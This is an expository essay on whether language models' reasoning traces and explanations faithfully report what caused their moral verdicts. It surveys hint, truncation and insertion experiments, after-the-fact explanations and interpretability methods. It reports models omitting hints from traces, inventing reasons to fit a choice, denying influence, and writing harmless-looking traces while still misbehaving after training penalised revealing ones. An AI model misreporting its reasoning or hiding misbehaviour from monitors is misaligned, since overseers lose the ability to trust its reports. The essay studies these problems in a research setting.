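Someone who asks a model about the lying coworker may see up to three texts that seem to explain the verdict. The reasoning trace comes before the answer. A *justification* comes with the answer, such as a sentence saying that the lie would damage the coworker's trust. If the person then asks why the model answered as it did, the model will write a third explanation.

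A model generates each token from the text before it, so anything in the trace can influence the verdict. A justification can do so only if the model writes it before the verdict, and an answer to a later question cannot do so at all. A later answer could still be accurate, as a person's memory can be. But the model often has less information than the questioner expects, because the conversation it sees by then usually no longer includes the trace, as Henselmans and colleagues point out.

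### Faithful explanations and good arguments

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually caused the verdict. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for this:

- Causal relevance: each step makes a difference. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step fails.
- Causal dependence: the answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on an ulterior cause.
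- Completeness: the explanation leaves out no critical cause, although it need not describe every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning meets the appropriate standards, such as logical correctness.

The last condition can conflict with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that a model may reason incorrectly, in which case a faithful report of its reasoning would be unsound. Suppose a model recommends telling the coworker the truth only because the question contains the word "lie". The explanation "I recommended honesty because you wrote 'lie'" would be faithful, but it would be a bad argument. If the model instead said "Honesty protects her trust in you", it would give a good argument but misreport how it reached its verdict. Moral competence depends on what produced the verdict, so a good argument is evidence of competence only if it is also faithful.

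Researchers often assume that reasoning traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used reasoning traces. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on this assumption. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Planting a hint

In the most common causal test, a researcher asks a question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

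Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models a subtle hint by arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one always came in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often went on choosing that position when it was wrong, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations justified the wrong answers in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

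Those models reasoned in writing only when a prompt told them to. Models trained to write out their reasoning mention hints more often, but far from always. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. R1's rate differed by 20 percentage points between the two studies, so it is not a fixed property of the model.

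A low rate shows that traces leave out causes, but it may understate how faithful they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a user adds "I think I was right to lie", and the model's verdict changes from "wrong" to "acceptable" after a trace about kindness. The user's opinion may have led the model to reason about kindness, and that reasoning may then have determined the verdict. The trace would be incomplete, but the reasoning in it would still have affected the verdict.

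A high rate of mentioning the hint wouldn't be enough either, because a trace that mentions it may still omit other causes or include steps that had no effect on the answer. The model may also have settled on the hinted answer before writing anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who predicted from a model's internal activity, before it began writing the trace, whether it would use a hint. Their predictions were as good as those of another model that read the whole trace.

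### Shortening, corrupting and replacing the trace

Researchers use hint tests to look for causes of a model's answer that are missing from the trace. To find out whether the trace itself affects the answer, they edit it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in four ways, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The traces averaged about four sentences.

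Researchers cut off a model's reasoning traces after every sentence and asked for an answer at each point. On three sets of fairly easy science questions, the answer with the full trace differed from the answer with no trace less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, the two answers differed more than 60% of the time.

Second, they put a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. They changed the 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model picked 4.67%, so the trace plainly affected its answer in this case.

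The other two edits ruled out less obvious explanations for the benefit. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, so the benefit did not come simply from having more tokens to compute with. Rewording the trace barely changed accuracy, so the model was not encoding useful information in the particular wording.

A verdict can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of it. *LIFT* (2025) gives a measure that detects this:

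effect of step i and everything after it = log p(answer | whole trace) − log p(answer | trace before step i)

If a model gives the verdict "wrong" a probability of 0.90 after the first two sentences of its trace and 0.95 after the whole trace, the remaining sentences have an effect of 0.05, measured as the change in the natural log of the probability. If the probability after two sentences is only 0.30, the effect is 1.15, and most of the model's confidence comes from the remaining sentences.

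Editing tests can mislead in both directions. A model may behave oddly after an edit because it would never have written such a trace, not because the edited step mattered. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models can reach an answer by several internal routes at once, so that when one is blocked another takes over. If the answer stays the same after a step is removed, that step may still have contributed to it in the original run.

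A trace can be accurate even if it comes too late to affect the verdict. A model could settle on "wrong" immediately because the coworker had not consented, and then write a trace that gives that reason. In Lanham and colleagues' test, cutting the trace short would leave the verdict unchanged, as it should for reasoning written after the fact, but the explanation would still be accurate.

Newer experiments insert text into the traces of reasoning models. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein and the other expected items appeared in more than 99% of answers. They then started the trace with a reason for leaving the expected item out. One reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Another, deliberately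 extreme, was that Einstein was human and the writer hated humans. With these insertions, the item appeared in 7 to 44% of answers, depending on the model and the reason.

The original *MoReBench* (2025) study includes a moral version of this test. Philosophers wrote traces for both sides of 30 dilemmas, and the researchers substituted these for the models' own. A trace arguing against a model's original choice changed that choice in 80.7 to 92.3% of cases, depending on the model. A trace arguing for it did so in 1.3 to 9.6%. The result shows that a model will follow a trace that argues for a particular action. It doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that traces are likely faithful in this setting, because a model that simply looked for the recommended action and repeated it would produce the same result, whatever the trace said about harm or consent. To test whether a model uses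 the considerations in a trace, an experimenter would have to change one of them and leave out the recommendation.

### Do moral questions need a trace?

A trace is more informative when the model cannot do the task without it. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it has to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Someone adding sixteen three-digit numbers on paper writes down running totals for the same reason, and a wrong total leads to a wrong answer.

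Lanham and colleagues' results mostly fit this. On the algebra problems, where the trace often changed the answer, writing one raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without a trace. Larger models, which can do more unaided, relied on traces less. On seven of the eight sets of questions, writing a trace changed the answer of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than that of a model with 175 billion.

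Many ordinary moral questions look more like the science questions than the algebra questions. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five recent models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. Each model answered every scenario three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

| Model | Verdict changed | Named a different moral theory | Average tokens of reasoning |
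|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

The models reached the same verdict with or without a reasoning trace in at least nine scenarios in ten. Some of the changes may be noise, because models sometimes gave different verdicts to the same scenario in the same setting. Reasoning changed the theory a model said it was applying more often than it changed the verdict, as one would expect if some of the reasoning described a verdict the model would have reached anyway.

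The figures are weaker evidence for some models than for others. Claude wrote only about a sentence or two of reasoning, which left little room for its verdict to change, and Gemini's reasoning could not be turned off completely. Many of the scenarios were also well-known trolley problems and similar dilemmas. Turning reasoning on brought the models somewhat closer together on the 21 scenarios where they had disagreed without it, but this result is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests Madur ran.

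A trace may affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't need it to answer correctly. In Lanham and colleagues' study, traces raised accuracy on a set of logic questions only from 42% to 43%, yet cutting them short changed the answers more than on any other set except algebra. Shortening a trace can also change a moral choice. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a case in which a model prioritized a dog over a camera with its full trace but chose the camera with each of three shortened versions. Across the eight scenes in that test, the effect of shortening varied between models and did not grow steadily with the amount removed.

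*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides the best evidence that moral content in a trace can matter. It examined two models that acted against their own moral judgment under pressure. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices toward that judgment more than a non-moral writing task of the same length did. For one of the models, OLMo-3, merely naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the improvement, so the rest came from something in the reasoning that a reminder did not supply.

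### Questions asked afterwards

Explanations given afterwards have done worse than traces in these experiments. Hao and colleagues asked their models why they had left Einstein off the list. When the extreme reason had been inserted into the trace, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it in 5.1% of its replies, Qwen3-235B in 17.9% and Qwen3-8B in 1.0%. With the plausible reason, the figures were 35.3%, 70.9% and 14.2%. The other replies usually gave respectable explanations unrelated to the inserted text, such as a wish to cover a range of fields.

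Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. But the rates are lower bounds, because a reply counted only if it both restated the inserted reason and attributed it to the model's own decision. The researchers also appear to have asked the question after every answer, including those that mentioned Einstein, which had no omission to explain. And a model may fail to report a reason without hiding it, because producing a plausible reason is a different task from finding the actual one.

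*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates these two tasks. Models were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. No secret choice existed, because every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state, yet the models' later answers were spread over the ten options. Once a model had named an option, its explanation fit that option, whichever it was. But when the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason into the text beforehand, the models recovered that reason. A model can therefore report a reason already in the text, but without one it writes a reason to fit the choice.

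This resembles how some people defended survey answers that Hall and colleagues had secretly reversed, and models are even worse at noticing such tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced a word in the earlier output of 19 models. Some models often remarked that something was odd, and sometimes attributed it to a typo or a playful choice of their own, but fewer than 0.1% of replies said that anyone had substituted a word.

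In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026), language models chose which of two groups to save, for example five young people or six old ones. Adding a sentence to the prompt that favoured one group shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average. Sometimes the sentence backfired, and choices shifted toward the other group. The researchers then asked the models whether there had been an attempt to influence the choice, and whether it had worked. In 78% of the backfiring cases, the models identified the sentence but denied that it had affected them. The exception was DeepSeek, whose choices backfired in only a few cases on this task. In 92% of those, it reported that the sentence had pushed it the other way.

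Some of those denials may be true, because the effect shows up only across many trials. Suppose a sentence raises the number of choices for the young from 50 to 70 out of 100. About 50 of those 70 choices would have been the same without the sentence, so "it didn't affect me" is true in those cases. If the model gave that denial in 78% of the 70 cases, or about 55, at least five denials would be false, but perhaps no more than 20. The model can't determine from the text of the conversation which denials are false, so it should have answered "I don't know."

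### Hidden and summarised traces

Outsiders often cannot run these tests on the most widely used models, because the developers don't release the traces. Hao and colleagues left out closed models for this reason. OpenAI returns an encrypted trace for GPT-5.4, while Anthropic and Google provide summaries for the Claude and Gemini models that Henselmans and colleagues tested.

A summary of a model's reasoning trace adds another step at which an explanation can go wrong. On MoReBench's scale, where 100 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro's final answers scored 74.3 and its summarised traces only 36.1. Qwen3-235B, whose full traces are public, scored 77.6 for its answers and 69.8 for its traces. Gemini's summaries may leave out considerations that were in the trace, or Gemini may first raise those considerations while writing the answer, after it has chosen a verdict. An outsider can't tell which happened,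 and the missing considerations could have shaped the verdict through the trace only if they were in it.

Seeing the full trace would not solve the problem if developers trained models to make their traces look good. Barez and colleagues cite experiments by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which training penalised traces that revealed misbehaviour. The models learned to write harmless-looking traces but continued to misbehave.

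### Defending a verdict under questioning

Henselmans and colleagues cross-examined nine models. They gave the models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer and let them reply in their own words. They treated each model's trace and its justification as two separate arguments to defend.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 first classified each argument by type, mostly using thirteen types described by the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues. One type is the argument from values, such as "Honesty matters, and telling the truth would serve it, so tell the truth." Another is the argument from consequences, such as "If you lie, she will walk into the meeting unprepared, so don't." Each type has its own *critical questions* about the points where such arguments tend to fail. For an argument from values, one question might be whether another value, such as kindness, matters more. Claude adapted the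 questions to the dilemma, and the model under test answered them.

Claude and GPT-5.4 then scored each defence on whether its claims were reasonable, relevant, and together sufficient to support the conclusion. Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two arguments and two judges would have produced 7,200 scored defences. Excluding GPT-5.4's encrypted traces and a few failed runs left 6,778. The judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and people settled the disagreements.

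The models generally defended their arguments well. Average scores ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 to 0.89 for GPT-5.4, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.5 means partly meeting the criteria. About 18% of defences failed at least one criterion. Claude and Llama accounted for two thirds of these, with failure rates of 54.8% and 50.6%. Most failures were for insufficient grounds and were accompanied by hedging, as models under questioning added "may" and "might" and narrowed their claims. Only 2.1% of defences outright contradicted or abandoned the original argument.

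All eight models with a readable trace or summary defended their reasoning better than their justifications. This is surprising, since the justification is the version written for a reader. The difference was small, at most 0.04 on the scale, and may have come from the way the researchers questioned the models. To ask a model about its trace, they had to paste the trace back into the conversation, so the model could draw on both texts, but it had only the justification when defending its justification. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

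The type of argument also differed between the trace and the justification in about 20% of dilemmas for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 42% for Llama, with the other models in between. Arguments from consequences rose from about 8% of traces to 16% of justifications, so an evaluator who read only the justifications would think these models give more weight to consequences than their traces suggest. But the type of argument can change even when the reason stays the same, since "Honesty protects her trust" and "if you lie, she will stop trusting you" can express the same concern. A single model also assigned all the labels.

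Some of the other results depend on the set-up too. Claude judged its own defences, although GPT-5.4 failed them at nearly the same rate. Llama often didn't follow the required answer format, so the judges sometimes scored its reasoning and answer mixed together.

### Would a facsimile fail?

Henselmans and colleagues designed the questioning on the premise that a facsimile should fail when challenged on the specific steps of its argument. The models mostly withstood these challenges, so the researchers consider the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis disconfirmed for these dilemmas. Their conclusion is right for a crude facsimile, one that has learned the usual verdict and a few stock phrases but can't answer a question about them.

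A good defence under questioning is much less convincing from a model that has learned from its training text how people answer objections. Kasat and colleagues found that models appeal to high principle in almost any dilemma, which suggests that they can easily produce at least the style of a good defence. The questioning also takes place after the verdict, and the game with the secret choice showed that models can produce a reason for whatever they happen to have said.

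A model's explanation is even weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict when a dilemma is ambiguous, because there are good arguments on both sides. When MoReBench's philosophers wrote their best arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference. If either verdict can be defended equally well, we can't infer much from the quality of a defence about why the model chose that verdict.

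As a control for how much the questioning reveals, researchers could take a verdict that a model had rejected, present it as the model's own, and ask the same critical questions. If the model defended it as well as its real verdict, the scores would measure skill in argument. One reason to expect a strong defence is that *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tend to stick with an answer shown to them as their own. This tendency largely disappeared when researchers attributed the same answer to another model.

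Explanations are more useful as predictions. If a model's explanation is that the lie was wrong because the coworker had not agreed to it, then the verdict should change when she has agreed. An evaluator can test that version in a new conversation, without the earlier explanation. If the verdict stays the same in case after case, the explanation was probably false, however well argued it was. If the verdict changes as predicted when only consent changes, the explanation was right that consent made a difference, though it could still be wrong about how.

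## Can examining a model's internals settle the question?

If a model's verdict changes whenever consent changes, consent must influence the verdict somehow. To find out how, researchers with a copy of the model can record every number it computes on the way to an answer. They can also change any of those numbers and run the model again. This research is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

### What there is to look at

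A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a *hidden state*, a list of usually thousands of numbers. Each layer changes the hidden states in two ways. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the end of a question can reflect the word "agreed" from several sentences before. Neurons then process each token's hidden state separately. The model computes the next token from the last token's hidden state.

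Single neurons can be hard to interpret. One in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore often look for *directions*, which are particular combinations of the numbers in a hidden state. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called *features*, and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them.

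Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 5, and the set contained the features (1, 1) and (0, 1). The state is 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1), so the features have strengths of 2 and 3. If the first is usually strong in texts about injury and the second in texts about permission, researchers might label them "harm" and "consent", but these labels are hypotheses. If the set instead contained (1, 0) and (0, 1), the features would have strengths of 2 and 5 in the same hidden state, and their labels might be quite different.

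### Reading, copying, removing and adding

The simplest way to examine a hidden state is to train a small program, a *probe*, to use it to predict something about the text. If a probe can predict whether the coworkers agreed to bluff, the hidden state contains information about their agreement, but the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use it.

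Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, found a gap of this kind in a moral task. They trained a tiny model with 104,000 parameters on people's choices in the Moral Machine survey, and worked out how much weight it gave to each type of character. From 45 neurons in its second layer, they could predict with about 95% accuracy which group those weights favoured. But removing those neurons lowered the model's agreement with the weights only from 92.1% to 90.8%. Always choosing the more common side would have given 77.7% agreement. Removing random sets of neurons of the same size had almost no effect, so the 45 neurons did contribute a little. Other neurons may have carried the same information, so the small drop doesn't prove that the model didn't use it.

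*Activation patching* is a better test of whether a model uses information. A researcher runs the model on both prompts of a minimal pair, then reruns one prompt with a component's output copied in from the other run. Suppose a model gives the verdict "wrong" a probability of 0.9 when the coworkers have not agreed to bluff and 0.2 when they have. If copying one attention head's output from the second run into the first lowers the probability to 0.55, that change alone reproduces half the difference between the two runs, since (0.9 − 0.55) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5.

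The copying can go in either direction. As Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, copying activity that lacks the relevant information into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while copying normal activity into a run that lacks the information tests whether it is sufficient.

Researchers can also remove a component, often by replacing its output with its average output over many prompts, so that it contributes the same thing regardless of the story. Other components may compensate for the loss. Removing any component may also damage the model in general, so researchers compare the result with the effect of removing random components.

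The remaining method, *steering*, adds a direction to the hidden state:

new hidden state = old hidden state + α × direction

where α sets the strength. If adding a "harm" direction makes verdicts harsher, that direction can affect verdicts, but it may not be what normally determines them. Someone can change the time on a clock by pushing its hands, although the hands don't drive the clock.

### Directions for moral values

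In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) combined reading and steering in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They assembled about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, plus a comparison set about breaches of social convention. To find a direction for care, they averaged the model's hidden states over the care scenarios and subtracted the average over the comparison scenarios.

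They then checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Half the models had only been pretrained. Even in these, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along its direction than the comparison posts did, for all 35 combinations of model and foundation. Some of the differences were slight, but across all 35, a labelled post scored higher than a comparison post more than 55% of the time, against 50% by chance. Pretraining alone is therefore enough for a model to learn to distinguish internally between kinds of moral concern. Later training strengthened some of these distinctions and weakened others.

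In the steering test, the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. Adding a foundation's direction raised agreement with items about that foundation, and subtracting it lowered agreement. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was close to proportional to the steering strength. Yu and colleagues also steered four of the models with the ten sparse autoencoder features that best matched each direction. Steering with these features had a larger effect than steering with the direction in 17 of 20 cases. The features were also more specific. In one version of Llama 3.1, for example, some of the features for care responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress.

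Yu and colleagues conclude that the models have structured moral concepts and don't merely mimic moral language. The structure is real, but a good mimic would need it too, because a model has to distinguish cruelty from disloyalty to continue posts about them correctly. The steering results also somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers reported each model's results at the layer where steering worked best. A model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters may still ignore whether anyone in a particular story gets hurt.

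### A criterion from an audit

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded the most active neurons while the model answered 54 moral prompts. An AI system had already described each neuron based on the texts that activated it most. The researchers counted a neuron as ethical if its description matched a list of moral terms.

About 5% of the recorded neurons counted as ethical under this rule. In variations on the trolley problem, the most active ethical neuron typically ranked third on the list of most active neurons, compared with ninth for classic dilemmas and policy questions. Many of the neurons ranked above it had descriptions that matched the setting, such as levers. Replacing the lever with a laser or a hypnotic trigger reordered the top eight neurons more than changing the people on the tracks did, but the researchers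 did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

Dasdan and colleagues warn against concluding from the neurons' descriptions that the model focused on the practical details of a dilemma when it should have considered the lives at stake. Judging a medical dilemma well requires medical knowledge, so a neuron described as responding to hospital treatment may carry the information that a patient will suffer. Conversely, a neuron described as ethical may respond only to moral vocabulary. The audit also measured neuron activity without changing it, so it could not show which neurons affected the verdict.

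Dasdan and colleagues therefore propose *mechanistic alignment* as a criterion for later studies. A model satisfies it for a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions, even when the wording and setting vary. The information can be spread across medical, legal and social features, so the model doesn't need special ethics neurons.

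A researcher could come close to testing whether a model meets Haas and colleagues' definition of moral competence by changing the candidate features and seeing whether the model's verdict changes. The prompts would keep the moral facts the same while varying the words. The researcher would also need non-moral prompts about the same subjects for comparison, several answers to each prompt, and people to check the descriptions of the neurons.

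As stated, the criterion leaves out the direction of the influence, so a model that detected harm accurately and always recommended the more harmful option would satisfy it. Specifying the right direction requires a moral judgment, as does choosing minimal pairs.

### Theft, bad manners and the word "morally"

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) used the most careful controls of these studies. It starts from a problem in earlier work. Researchers had often called a head or feature "moral" because it affected how a model completed a phrase such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". Such a component might respond to moral content, but it might also respond to any judgment of conduct, including one about manners or prudence, or simply to the word "morally".

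To separate these possibilities, they wrote minimal pairs of short phrases. In a moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In a pair about prudence, someone inspects or forgets the tent before a camping trip, and in a pair about manners, a guest greets or avoids the host. Other pairs concerned taste or the use of evidence, and some were descriptive and involved no judgment of anyone. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs. The researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed: 80 moral pairs, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive ones.

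They gave each phrase to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is". They scored each model's judgment by adding up the probabilities of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracting those of 14 negative ones. The difference between the scores for the two versions of a pair measures how much more positively the model rates the better version.

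Liga and colleagues had already picked out ten attention heads in each model using a separate set of moral pairs. They copied each head's output from the better version of a pair into the worse one and recorded how far the score moved. Directly comparing the effects on moral and neutral pairs was misleading. In one small Llama model, the effects differed significantly for 442 of 512 heads, mostly because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral pairs.

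The researchers therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect:

share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

Suppose the ten heads have a combined effect of 0.06 on a moral pair and 0.02 on a pair about manners, while all the heads together have effects of 0.30 and 0.10. The ten heads' effect is three times as large on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 20% in both cases.

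The models used the same ten heads to judge moral violations, such as theft, and breaches of other norms, such as rude remarks. If the heads specialised in morality, their share should be clearly larger for the moral pairs. The ratio of their share for moral pairs to their share for other norms averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" (uncertainty range 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it. The heads were not just responding to "morally", because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

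The heads also responded to more than conduct. The researchers later added pairs such as winning or losing a raffle, where something good or bad happens to a person but nobody has done wrong. The heads had the same share for these pairs as for the norms, at least without the word "morally".

Removing the ten heads showed that the models relied on them. With the word "morally", removal typically cut the models' preference for the better version of a pair by 23% for moral pairs and 28% for pairs about other norms. The researchers then used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, an established test of moral judgment, such as training a large dog to shake hands (acceptable) and smothering a crying baby (unacceptable). Removing the heads cut the difference between the scores for acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads cut it by 1 to 3%.

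More than 60% of the difference remained, so the ten heads only partly account for these judgments. When the models had to choose between "Option A" and "Option B", some didn't seem to rely on those heads at all. For moral pairs, removing the located heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models.

The sparse autoencoder features responded more to the word "morally" than to moral content. In one model, 91 features had an average activity of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones in words like "typically", so the researchers swapped the endings. Average activity then rose to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the moral ones. In the new pairs, a phrase about a harvest after steady rain activated such features almost as much as a moral phrase did, as long as "is morally"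 followed it.

The models can distinguish moral questions from other kinds. When asked to complete "is a matter of", they chose the same standard as the human raters for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five standards. This information is also easy to read from the models' internals, but it seems to have little effect on their verdicts. A probe identified the standard from the output of the ten heads with 83% accuracy, and it did just as well with ten random heads. In seven of eight models, removing or exchanging the direction that carried the information weakened the preference in moral pairs by only 2 to 11%.

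### Does a shared circuit count against moral reasoning?

A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out some task. The lack of a circuit reserved for morality wouldn't show that a model isn't making moral judgments, because people may not have one either. Some psychologists think that moral judgment is a distinct capacity, while others think that people evaluate theft and bad manners with the same general capacity. If the second view is true, people reason morally without a capacity reserved for it.

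The more serious worry is that the heads might respond only to whether a phrase sounds pleasant. "Mocking" sounds unpleasant and "comforting" sounds pleasant, but losing a raffle is also unpleasant without being wrong. A circuit that added up pleasant and unpleasant associations would process all of these phrases in the same way, as the located heads did. It would often give the right verdict but would still be a facsimile of moral reasoning.

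The results fit both moral competence and a facsimile of it. A general evaluation circuit could produce a competent verdict if it received information about harm and consent, or a facsimile's verdict if it received only the tone of the words. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet say exactly what the heads compute.

An experiment could separate tone from morality by using stories that differ morally but sound equally pleasant. For example, two stories about a bluff in a rehearsed negotiation could differ only in whether a coworker answered "yes" or "no" when asked if bluffing was allowed. The experimenter would first check that the model's verdicts differ, then copy the heads' output from one story into the other. If the verdict changed, that would show that information about consent passes through the circuit. Swapping "yes" and "no" in an answer to an irrelevant question would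 show whether the circuit had merely reacted to those words.

The study provides limited evidence about models in ordinary use because the models, even those trained for conversation, completed short phrases without a conversation or a reasoning trace. A model that writes several pages before its verdict might weigh the considerations in quite different places.

### Two algorithms in one network

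Besides identifying the components that affect a verdict, a full explanation would include an algorithm, such as "condemn the act if it harms someone who has not consented", and show where the network carries out each step. Researchers can test such a proposal for *causal alignment* by matching each intermediate result in the algorithm, such as "someone is harmed", with a part of the network. They then change both in the same way and compare the outputs. The *interchange accuracy* is the proportion of these changes after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

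A staircase light with a switch at each end gives a simple example. The light is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call XOR, short for "exclusive or". At least two algorithms give this result:

- The light is on if at least one switch is up and it is not true that both are.
- The light is on if only the first switch is up or only the second is.

Now take a small network whose first layer has three neurons. Neuron p is 1 if at least one switch is up, q is 1 if both are up, and k is 1 if the first is up. Otherwise they are 0. The second layer has two neurons, and any negative result becomes 0:

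- r = k + p − q − 1
- s = p − k − q

The light is on if r + s is at least 1.

| Switches up | p | q | k | r | s | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Off |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | On |
| Second only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Off |

We can test the first algorithm by matching "at least one" with p and "both" with q. If we run the network with only the first switch up, but copy in q = 1 from a run with both up, r is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and s is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which becomes 0, so the light goes off. The algorithm also turns the light off when we change its result for "both" to true. The network and the algorithm agree on every other swap of p or q too, so the algorithm scores 1.

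For the second algorithm, we match "only the first" with r and "only the second" with s. If we run the network with only the first switch up and copy in s = 1 from a run with only the second up, r + s becomes 2 and the light stays on, as it should under the algorithm. This algorithm also scores 1, so two different algorithms are perfectly aligned with the same network.

The test does rule some algorithms out. A third algorithm turns the light on if exactly one of the statements "at least one switch is up" and "both switches are up" is true. It gives the right result for every setting of the switches, so no behavioural test could distinguish it from the other two. But if q = 1 is copied into a run with no switch up, the network keeps the light off while this algorithm turns it on. This is the only one of the 16 possible swaps of q that the algorithm fails, so it scores 15/16, or 0.94, for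 that step.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for such explanations in a network that had learned XOR from examples and had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tried two candidate algorithms and found that both could be matched perfectly to parts of the network, in 159 ways altogether. They also tried the reverse, finding circuits first and interpreting them afterwards. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps.

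An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria. None of the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one perfect match with an algorithm. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

These networks are far simpler than a language model, and the number of explanations fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, which may rule out many rival explanations, but it also has vastly more components from which explanations could be built. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem doesn't seem to be confined to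 the smallest networks.

### What to do about rival explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. In the staircase network, this would rule out an account that mentions only one layer. A fuller account would include both algorithms, because the first layer computes the steps of one and the second layer computes the steps of the other. Choosing the simplest explanation is less satisfactory, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

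Another reply is to check explanations with several methods. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with five language models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing "D" when "A B C" appeared again after "A B C D". An automated search using rare, common and in-between tokens found 75 circuits. The circuits looked different from one another, and those for rare tokens were larger.

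But connections that the search had found only for rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections most circuits shared were enough to produce at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activity from runs with rare tokens could also replace activity from runs with common tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences were by-products of the search and that the circuits carried out the same computation. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the difference.

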